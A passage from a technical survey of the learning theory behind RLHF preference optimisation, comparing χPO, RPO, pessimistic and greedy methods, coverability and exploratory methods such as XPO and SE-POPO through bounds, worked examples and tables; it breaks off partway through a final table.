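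$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

With $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the two penalties together are the average of $\frac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ over the reference policy. The derivative of this function is $z+\log z$. Setting the marginal gain equal across responses, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) + Z(x), \qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

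As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels from every comparison, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the loss of $\chi^2$-preference optimization, or χPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}(\pi) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\!\left[\beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}\right)-\beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)\right]\right).$$

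Clipping limits the reward difference to the range from $-2R$ to $2R$. The only other change from DPO is the link function, which is $z+\log z$ instead of $\log z$.

The new link function makes the optimal policy much less sensitive to the reward. The same argument as for the KL penalty bounds the ratio. Some response has a ratio of at most 1, and so a $\phi$ of at most 1. The values of $\phi$ differ by at most $R/\beta$, so none exceeds $1+R/\beta$. Since $z\le\phi(z)$ whenever $z\ge1$, no ratio exceeds $1+R/\beta$ either. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, this bound is 21, compared with $5\times10^8$ for the KL penalty.

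### An example in which no KL penalty works

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on a problem with four possible responses. The example here uses 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/2,000, and a filler response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 1/2 and the filler has a reward of 0. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which is which. About 14% of data sets contain neither rare response. Both candidate reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. The table shows the policies the learner would then produce.

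| Penalty | β | Safe response | Bad rare response | Loss relative to the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.032 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.50 |
| KL | 0.145 | 94.0% | 3.0% | 0.030 |
| KL | 1 | 62.2% | 0.1% | 0.19 |
| χPO | 0.032 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.004 |

The KL penalty can still work in this example if $\beta$ is chosen carefully. The full construction prevents this by adding a second prompt on which the safe response is only slightly better than the rest. A $\beta$ large enough to avoid a large loss on the first prompt then keeps the policy too close to the reference policy on the second, and the loss is at least of order $1/\log n$ for every $\beta$. With a million comparisons, rare responses that are a thousand times rarer, and an advantage of 0.036 on the second prompt, the KL penalty with the best $\beta$ loses about 0.007 on average, while χPO with $\beta=0.001$ loses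 about 0.00006.

### The guarantee for χPO

Let $V$ be the largest difference in implicit reward, $\beta\phi(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, between two responses under any policy in the class $\Pi$, and let

$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\bar C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon + \beta\,\bar C^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

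for every comparison policy $\pi^*$ at once. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{\bar C^{\pi^*}}$ makes all three terms equal to $\sqrt{\bar C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and depends only on the coverage of $\pi^*$.

As in the proof for DPO, the learned policy maximises the penalised objective for its own implicit reward, so its loss is at most the amount by which that objective undervalues $\pi^*$ plus the amount by which it overvalues $\hat\pi$. The first amount is at most the reward error under $\pi^*$ plus the penalty on $\pi^*$, which gives the first two terms of the bound. The second amount is at most

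$$\sqrt{1+2D}\;\varepsilon-\beta D \;\le\; \varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}, \qquad D = D_{\chi^2}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The penalty grows faster than the possible error, so the error can exceed the penalty by at most a small constant, even if the learned policy has moved far from the data. Up to that constant, the penalised objective is a lower bound on the policy's true value, which gives pessimism without a search. A KL penalty can't cancel the error in this way, because $D$ can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

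Bounding the implicit reward already limits the ratio for every policy in the class to about $V/\beta$, which is a form of global coverage. Huang and colleagues point out that using only this fact would give a weaker theorem. The error under the learned policy would then be of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt\beta$, and the best choice of $\beta$ would give a loss that shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$.

The result still has three limitations. The factor $e^{2R}$ in $\varepsilon$ is 7.4 for $R=1$ but about 22,000 for $R=5$. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of $\pi^*$, which is unknown, and if $\beta$ is chosen without it, the loss grows with $\bar C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. The coefficient also does not account for the structure of the reward class. FREEHAND can compete with a policy whose responses never appear in the data if the reward class allows extrapolation to those responses,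 but χPO has no such guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Under general preferences, no learner is guaranteed to succeed if the data cover only the equilibrium policy. However, Huang and colleagues prove that an iterative version of χPO works if the data cover a policy that does nearly as well against the learned policy as its strongest rival.

### χPO in practice

Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline, and the table gives average win rates over three runs.

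| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting (first row), the difference is within the noise. χPO tolerates long training and small $\beta$ better than DPO, which collapses there. This fits the theory, but χPO's stronger penalty could also explain it. At the same $\beta$, χPO adds a $\chi^2$ term to the KL term, and its policies did stay closer to the reference policy. Larger values of $\beta$ might have protected DPO too, but the experiment did not test them. χPO also got worse with four passes at $\beta=0.05$, so the stopping point still matters despite the stronger penalty.

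### A supervised loss as pessimism

Some developers add an ordinary supervised loss to DPO, which trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this combination from a game against a pessimistic reward function. It resembles the penalised version of FREEHAND that Zhan and colleagues suggested, with a KL term added:

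$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline distribution of responses. As in that version, the adversary that picks $r$ incurs a penalty for contradicting the data.

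Suppose for now that the adversary can move first without changing the solution. The best reply to a reward $r$ is then the familiar regularised optimum $\pi_r$, whose regularised value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves $\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y')$, which equals $-\beta\log(\pi_r(y'\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x))$. Only one minimisation remains:

$$\min_\pi\ \Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

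The second term is a supervised loss on responses from the baseline. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the method is DPO plus imitation of those responses. Liu and colleagues call it regularized preference optimization (RPO).

For the original game, they prove that the loss in true reward relative to any policy $\pi$ is at most of order

$$\frac{(1+e^R)^2\big(C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)^2+1\big)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sqrt n},$$

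where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues, with the baseline as the reference distribution. Unlike $\bar C^\pi$, this coefficient gives credit for extrapolation. The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is 14 for $R=1$ and about 22,000 for $R=5$. The theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the weight on the supervised loss is only of order $1/n$.

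The guarantee applies to RPO only if the order of play doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues prove that it doesn't when the reward class is convex, meaning that the average of any two reward functions in the class is also in the class. Linear rewards form a convex class, but the functions a fixed-size neural network can compute generally do not.

Huang and colleagues use their example with two rare responses to prove that the condition matters. The two candidate reward functions are mirror images, so the supervised loss is the same for both and cannot distinguish them, whatever its weight. RPO may then choose the wrong function and fail just as DPO does. In the original game, the policy must perform well under both functions, so it almost always gives the safe response. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, RPO would select that average, which gives each rare response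 a reward of 1/2, and the policy would again almost always give the safe response.

A class of two functions is an extreme case, and the class of functions a large network can represent may be much closer to convex. Liu and colleagues report that RPO outperformed DPO on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, for two 7-billion-parameter models in the Zephyr series. RPO also reduced the fall in the probability of preferred responses. These gains do not show that the supervised loss acts as pessimism in a neural network, because imitating good responses could help for other reasons.

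### Faster learning when the penalty counts

All of these guarantees judge the policy by its true reward. For reward minus the KL penalty, written $J_\beta$, much faster rates are possible. Substituting $r^*=\beta\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$ into the objective, where $\pi^*_\beta$ is its optimal policy, gives an identity that Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, also uses:

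$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

The KL divergence is quadratic near its minimum. If the estimated reward is off by a small amount $e$, the log-ratio between the learned policy and the optimal one is of order $e/\beta$, and the loss is of order $\beta(e/\beta)^2=e^2/\beta$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta=1$. Overestimating the difference by 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.2 gives a loss of about 0.004. Since $e^2$ shrinks as $1/n$ with $n$ samples, so does the loss, and the number of samples needed to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

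This argument does not establish which policy the data must cover. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, start from a known bound that averages the squared reward error over an intermediate policy, which is optimal for some blend of the true and estimated rewards. With an ordinary estimate, that policy could be almost any policy, so earlier proofs assumed global coverage. Zhao and colleagues use a pessimistic estimate that, with high probability, is never above the true reward. Shifting the blend from the true reward toward this estimate lowers rewards most where the estimate is least accurate, so the intermediate policy gives those responses less probability. The average squared error is therefore largest under $\pi^*_\beta$, and covering that one policy is enough.

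When the learner observes rewards directly, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{D^2\log\mathcal N}{\beta n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient $D^2$ measures how much two reward functions that nearly agree on the data can disagree about the responses of $\pi^*_\beta$. For linear rewards it is an average of squared feature norms. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to comparisons, as do Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, whose bound includes an extra factor of $e^R$. The algorithm subtracts an uncertainty allowance from every estimated reward, and computing that allowance exactly requires a search over pairs of functions in the class. For neural networks only heuristics are available.

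Zhao and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the largest ratio $C$ between $\pi^*_\beta$ and the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a small enough $\varepsilon$, some problem requires at least on the order of

$$C\log\mathcal N\cdot\min\left\{\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

samples. They prove this for values of $C$ up to $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, which is 148 at $\beta=0.05$. The faster rate helps only when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it reduces the number of samples by a factor of five.

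In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) work out the transition up to logarithmic factors when each of $A$ responses to $S$ prompts has its own reward. The loss is of order $SAC/(\beta n)$ when $\beta$ is above $\sqrt{SAC/n}$, and of order $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ when it is below. With one prompt, four responses, $C=2$ and 1,000 observed rewards, the threshold is about 0.09. The loss is then of order 0.008 at $\beta=1$ and 0.09 below the threshold. No method can do better in either range, so the problem returns to the slower rate of ordinary reward maximisation as the penalty weakens.

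A fast rate for $J_\beta$ therefore does not give a fast rate for the true reward. For any comparison policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Only the bracket shrinks as $n$ grows. For a policy that always gives a response whose reference probability is 1/2, the last term is 0.035 at $\beta=0.05$. Driving that term to zero requires decreasing $\beta$ as $n$ grows, and if $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the bracket is again of order $1/\sqrt n$.

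A smaller $\beta$ also moves $\pi^*_\beta$ towards rarer responses. In the example with two rare responses, $\pi^*_\beta$ at $\beta=0.032$ almost always gives the good rare response, so its ratio to the reference policy is about 2,000 on that response. This makes the fast-rate bound for $J_\beta$ useless with 1,000 comparisons, even though the data cover the safe response well and χPO can compete with the safe response.

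The choice of penalty also changes the coverage requirement. Zhao and colleagues obtain a loss of order $\log\mathcal N/(\beta n)$ without pessimism or any coverage condition when the objective subtracts a $\chi^2$ penalty. The last term in the bound of Huang and colleagues, $\varepsilon^2/\beta$, has the same form. The other two terms in their bound depend on coverage because Huang and colleagues judge the policy by its true reward and the comparison policy may be far from the reference policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, again with a pessimistic method.

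### Greedy learning without pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* goes further and drops pessimism from the KL-regularised problem. The learner fits a reward by maximum likelihood and returns the policy that maximises the regularised objective under that estimate. The ratio limit applies to every policy it could return, so the error under any of them is at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times the error under the reference policy. The data therefore only have to cover the reference policy, which they do if the responses are sampled from it.

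The theorem puts the cost of this simplicity in its constant. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses from the reference policy, the learner reaches a loss of $\varepsilon$ in $J_\beta$ with

$$n \ge \frac{6\,e^{1+2/\beta}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. The first factor is 121 at $\beta=1$ and about $8\times10^{19}$ at $\beta=0.05$. For general preferences the exponent is $8/\beta$, and the corresponding factors are about 95,000 and $8\times10^{74}$. The rate in $\varepsilon$ is the same as with pessimism, but Ji and colleagues note that the dependence on $1/\beta$ is exponentially worse.

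The example with two rare responses shows why pessimism still matters at realistic sample sizes. When the greedy learner picks the wrong reward function at $\beta=0.032$, it loses 1.0 in $J_\beta$, while a policy that always gives the safe response loses only 0.28. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires far more samples than the 1,000 comparisons in the example.

Kang studies greedy learning with another target, the true reward of the response that the learned reward ranks highest. If every reward function in the class has a best response that beats all others by at least a fixed margin, the expected loss shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-cn}$, so about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons are enough to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$. The proof gives no formula for $c$, which can be tiny. The two reward functions in the example meet Kang's conditions, but a learner can't tell them apart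 until a rare response appears. The probability that none has appeared after $n$ comparisons is about $e^{-n/500}$. If each rare response had a reference probability of one in a billion, the exponential decline would begin only after hundreds of millions of comparisons.

The table compares the targets and the constants behind each rate, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the function class.

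| Method | Judged by | Policy the data must cover | Loss | Large constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | true reward | any chosen comparison policy | $\sqrt{\bar C^\pi/n}$ with the best β | $Ve^{2R}$ |
| RPO, convex reward class | true reward | any chosen comparison policy | $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)^2/\sqrt n$ | $(1+e^R)^2$ |
| Pessimism with a KL penalty | reward minus penalty | the regularised optimum | $D^2/(\beta n)$ | $e^R$ for comparisons; $D^2$ can grow as $e^{R/\beta}$ |
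| Greedy learning with a KL penalty | reward minus penalty | the reference policy | $1/(\beta n)$ | $e^{2/\beta}$ for $R=1$ |
| Greedy choice of the top response | true reward, with a margin | the reference policy | $e^{-cn}$ | $1/c$, unspecified |

Reward minus the penalty is the right target if developers value closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, for example because it preserves abilities that the reward model does not measure. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward model, the right target is the true reward. In that case, covering one good policy is enough for χPO under the Bradley–Terry model, provided that "covering" means that the reference policy gives reasonable probability to the good policy's responses.

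## Can collecting new comparisons make up for poor coverage?

New comparisons can make up for poor coverage, but the learner has to sample the missing responses before labellers can judge them. If the KL penalty is weak and the reference policy rarely gives the best response, sampling from the current policy can take a very long time to find it. Exploration bonuses, which push the policy towards responses with uncertain rewards, avoid this delay in theory. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how varied the policies or rewards in the class are, and could also be enormous for a large neural network.

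### Learning in rounds

In each round, the learner samples two responses to a new prompt, obtains a label and refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. Theorists usually measure its performance by regret, which is the policy's suboptimality summed over $T$ rounds. If regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the average suboptimality per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

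Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. A has reward 0, and B has reward 1 but a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy gives B 99.8% of the time. A learner that starts from the reference policy and samples both responses from its current policy will take about 500,000 rounds on average to see B. Until then it only compares A with itself, which provides no information, and its regularised loss is 0.31 in every round.

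Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They prove that for any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem on which online DPO can still lose at least 1/8 after $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$ but only 6 at $\beta=0.05$, so the bound is far below the delay in the example.

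### Coverability

Coverage describes a particular data distribution. Coverability describes a policy class, and it is the best coverage of the whole class that any single data distribution could achieve:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)=\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

In the example, the reference policy's coverage coefficient for a policy that always answers B is a million. But a distribution that gives A and B equally often covers every policy with a coefficient of 2, so coverability is at most 2. The learner does not need to know this distribution in advance.

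For a single prompt, coverability equals $\sum_y\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y\mid x)$. No distribution $\mu$ can have a smaller coverage coefficient $C$, because $C\mu(y)$ must be at least the largest probability that any policy gives $y$, and summing over $y$ shows that $C$ is at least the sum of those largest probabilities. Choosing $\mu(y)$ in proportion to them achieves this minimum. Coverability is therefore never more than the number of policies, and it is small if the policies mostly favour the same responses. If, for each of a billion responses, the class contains a policy that nearly always gives that response, coverability is about a billion.

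Xie and colleagues introduced coverability in their 2022 paper on online reinforcement learning. They proved that an existing optimistic algorithm has regret of order $H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}T}$ over $H$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner observes rewards and its value functions satisfy a condition stronger than realizability. They also showed that the existence of data covering one good policy is not enough for efficient online learning. Such data always exist, because a policy's own responses cover it perfectly, so assuming they exist does not make the problem easier.

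### The eluder dimension

Other analyses measure the reward class instead, by how many times a comparison can surprise the learner. Let $\Delta_{r,r'}(z)$ be the amount by which two reward functions disagree about the reward difference in comparison $z$. The uncertainty about comparison $z_t$ after the earlier ones is

$$U_t^2=\sup_{r,r'\in\mathcal R}\frac{\Delta_{r,r'}(z_t)^2}{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\Delta_{r,r'}(z_i)^2},$$

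and the eluder dimension is the largest value of $\sum_{t=1}^T\min\{1,U_t^2\}$ over all sequences of $T$ comparisons. $U_t$ is large if two functions that nearly agree on the past comparisons disagree about the next one.

Suppose A and B are the only responses, and the class contains two reward functions whose reward gaps between A and B differ by 1. With $\lambda=1$, the first comparison of A with B contributes 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, so 1,000 comparisons contribute only 7.5. Now suppose there are 1,000 responses and a baseline. One candidate function gives every response a reward of 0, and each of the others gives a reward of 1 to a single response. Comparing each response with the baseline in turn contributes 1 every time, because the earlier comparisons give no information about the next response. The eluder dimension over 1,000 rounds is therefore 1,000, the largest possible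 value.

Coverability can be much smaller than the eluder dimension when the KL penalty is strong. In the second example, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, a reward of 1 raises a response's probability by a factor of about 2.7, so the coverability of the regularised policies is also about 2.7. At $\beta=0.05$, each policy nearly always gives its favoured response, and coverability rises to about 1,000.

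For linear rewards with $d$ features, the eluder dimension is of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors. Xiong and colleagues' iterative algorithm, the linear precursor of the newer methods, takes one response from the greedy policy and the other from a policy chosen to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, the algorithm needs about $d$ rounds of roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons each, or $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ in all. Xiong and colleagues also studied a hybrid method, which combines existing comparisons with new ones. Xie and colleagues point out that such methods explore only passively, so they still need a reference policy with good coverage.

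### Exploratory preference optimization

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) adds one term to DPO. In each round, it samples a response $y_t$ from the current policy and another, $y_t'$, from the reference policy. After the labeller compares them, the next policy minimises

$$t\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(y_i'\mid x_i),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

The new term rewards the policy for making the reference responses less likely. It has the same form as the supervised loss in RPO, the pessimistic method of Liu and colleagues, but with the opposite sign. The derivation of RPO shows that giving a response a low probability corresponds to a reward function under which the learner could improve a lot on that response. XPO therefore favours such reward functions, whereas RPO favours those that leave little room for improvement.

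In the example with A and B, comparing A with itself gives a constant DPO loss. The new term then moves probability from A to B, so the learner soon samples B and gets a label for it. Offline DPO can also move probability to unseen responses, but it collects no new comparisons to correct the shift if those responses are bad.

The proof starts from an exact formula for the loss. Let $g=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r^*$ be the error in the policy's implicit reward. Then

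$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\beta\log\pi(y'\mid x)-\beta\log\pi^*_\beta(y'\mid x)\big]+\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g(x,y)-g(x,y')\big].$$

The optimism term keeps the first expectation from being large and positive. The second expectation is the average error in a reward difference over the pairs the learner will sample next. If a policy has a large loss, this error must therefore be large, and the comparisons collected on those pairs will correct it.

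Coverability limits how often this can happen. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that achieves $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, and call a response unfamiliar until the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu(y)$. No policy gives a response more than $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu(y)$ in one round, so the total probability spent on unfamiliar responses over all rounds is at most about $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. For familiar responses, the past data limit the error. With high probability, the best policy found in $T$ rounds satisfies

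$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ (V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, rewards between 0 and $R$, a policy class that contains $\pi^*_\beta$, and implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ between $-V$ and $V$. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta$ can shrink as $T$ grows, which turns the result into a guarantee for the true reward.

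The recommended $\alpha$ depends on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, which developers do not know, and choosing the best policy from the rounds requires separate validation data. The objective is non-convex even for softmax-linear policies. Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimise as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

### Removing the exponential factor in the reward range

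The factor $e^{2R}$ arises because labels barely change once the reward difference is large, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square. Xie and colleagues called this exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that a learner can avoid this dependence by changing what it compares.

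Suppose the reference response has reward 0, the current policy's response 9 and the best response 10. Against the reference response, the current response wins 99.988% of the time and the best one 99.995%, so labellers would need a huge number of comparisons to tell them apart. Against another response with reward 9, the current response wins 50% of the time and the best one 73%.

The SE-POPO algorithm therefore replaces the opponent in stages. In each stage, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the opponent, a fixed sampler that starts as the reference policy. An exploration bonus favours policies with a high predicted chance of beating the sampler. The learned policy then becomes the sampler for the next stage. If the best response beats the sampler almost every time, a policy with nearly the same win rate must also be better than the sampler by a constant amount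 of reward. About $R$ stages therefore produce a sampler close enough to the best response for comparisons to be informative. From then on, a shortfall in win rate of $p$ corresponds to a shortfall in reward of at most $20Rp$.

The total number of comparisons is of order $dR^7\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. At $R=5$, $R^7$ is about 78,000, while XPO's factor $e^{4R}$ is about 490 million. The main theorem assumes that choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model and are also linear in $d$ known features. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy at once with few features, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to general classes using another complexity measure. The theorem also requires the best policy to have a moderate KL divergence from the reference policy. This condition is mild, because even a policy that always gives a response with a reference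 probability of one in a million has a divergence of only about 14.

One experiment compared two choices of opponent when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with iterative DPO. After three rounds, sampling both responses from the latest policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model and an average reward of −0.02. Sampling one of the two responses from the starting model instead gave a win rate of 89.4% and an average reward of −2.63. (The paper's table lists these two rewards the other way around, apparently by mistake, since its main results give −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO.) Two policies can therefore have similar win rates against a weak opponent even when one has a clearly lower average reward.

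Xie and colleagues report that sampling both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. SE-POPO avoids this by holding the opponent fixed within each stage. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later methods that also target win rates to avoid the exponential factor.

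### Logarithmic regret

Regret can grow much more slowly than $\sqrt T$ if the objective includes the KL penalty. As in the offline case, the regularised loss is of order $e^2/\beta$ for a reward error of $e$. If $e^2$ shrinks as $1/t$, the losses add up to order $\log T$. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the first bound of this kind, of order

$$\frac{d_E}{\beta}\log(|\mathcal R|\,T),$$

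where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension. The learner observes rewards directly and adds a bonus to uncertain ones.

When each of $K$ responses has its own reward, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives an upper bound on regret of order $(K/\beta)\log^2T$, up to smaller factors, and a lower bound of order $(K/\beta)\log T$. When the KL penalty $\beta$ is weak, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. With four responses, a million rounds and $\beta=0.1$, the logarithmic lower bound is about 550 and the square-root rate is about 7,400, ignoring constants. At $\beta=0.001$, the logarithmic formula would give about 55,000, which is more than 7,400, so the square-root rate applies.

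### When sampling is random enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a logarithmic regret bound for learning from comparisons without an exploration bonus. In each round, the algorithm samples one response from the policy that maximises the regularised objective under the current maximum likelihood estimate, and the other from the reference policy. Like the offline bound, this regret bound contains a factor exponential in $1/\beta$, so the result does not rule out the need for exploration.

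*When Greedy Sampling Explores* works out that factor and removes the eluder dimension. For rewards between 0 and 1, any two regularised policies give a response probabilities within a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ of each other, so every past policy covers the current one. After $t$ rounds, the current policy's mean squared error is at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times an average that shrinks as $1/t$. Adding up the losses gives regret of order

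$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{|\mathcal R|\,T}{\delta}.$$

Under general preferences, the exponent becomes $3/\beta$. A better proof of the version with the eluder dimension reduces the constant at $\beta=1$ from about 8,100 to 2.7.

The paper also analyses optimistic methods and finds that the greedy bound is better than theirs when $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is smaller than the eluder dimension. With a million rounds, $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is about 100 at $\beta=1$ and about $3\times10^{18}$ at $\beta=0.05$. The eluder dimension grows by at most 1 per round, so it is at most a million here, and the greedy bound cannot be better at $\beta=0.05$.

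The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics. Greedy sampling is enough if $e^{1/\beta}$ is small enough to count as a constant, and the argument for deliberate exploration applies when $\beta$ is small and good responses are rare. Kang's result that greedy learning has bounded total regret when judged only by its top-ranked response does not rule out the need for exploration. Like Kang's offline result, it requires a fixed margin and has an unspecified constant, which can include the hundreds of thousands of rounds before the learner first sees B.

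Small simulations are consistent with this division. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* used three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, with observed rewards and 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had lower regret than optimism when the penalty was strong or moderate, and higher regret when it was very weak. In the comparison-based simulations at $\beta=1$ in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the methods improved at similar rates, but greedy sampling had slightly higher regret.

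### How on-policy DPO improves its own coverage

New comparisons can also help without a bonus because each improvement in the policy makes the next batch more informative. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves this for softmax-linear policies. In each round, the learner samples $n$ pairs from its current policy, obtains labels, and fits DPO to the new batch while keeping the original reference policy in the loss.

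The analysis measures coverage by how much the features vary under the sampling policy compared with the optimal policy. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy whose weights are within distance $r$ of the optimal ones. It is 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. If the error before a round is $r_k$, the error after it is at most $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

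and $a$ collects the other constants and a logarithm. The table starts from an error of 5 and uses the worst case, $C(r)=e^{2r}$, with $n=22{,}026\,a$.

| Round | Error before the round | Coverage coefficient | Error after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 1 |
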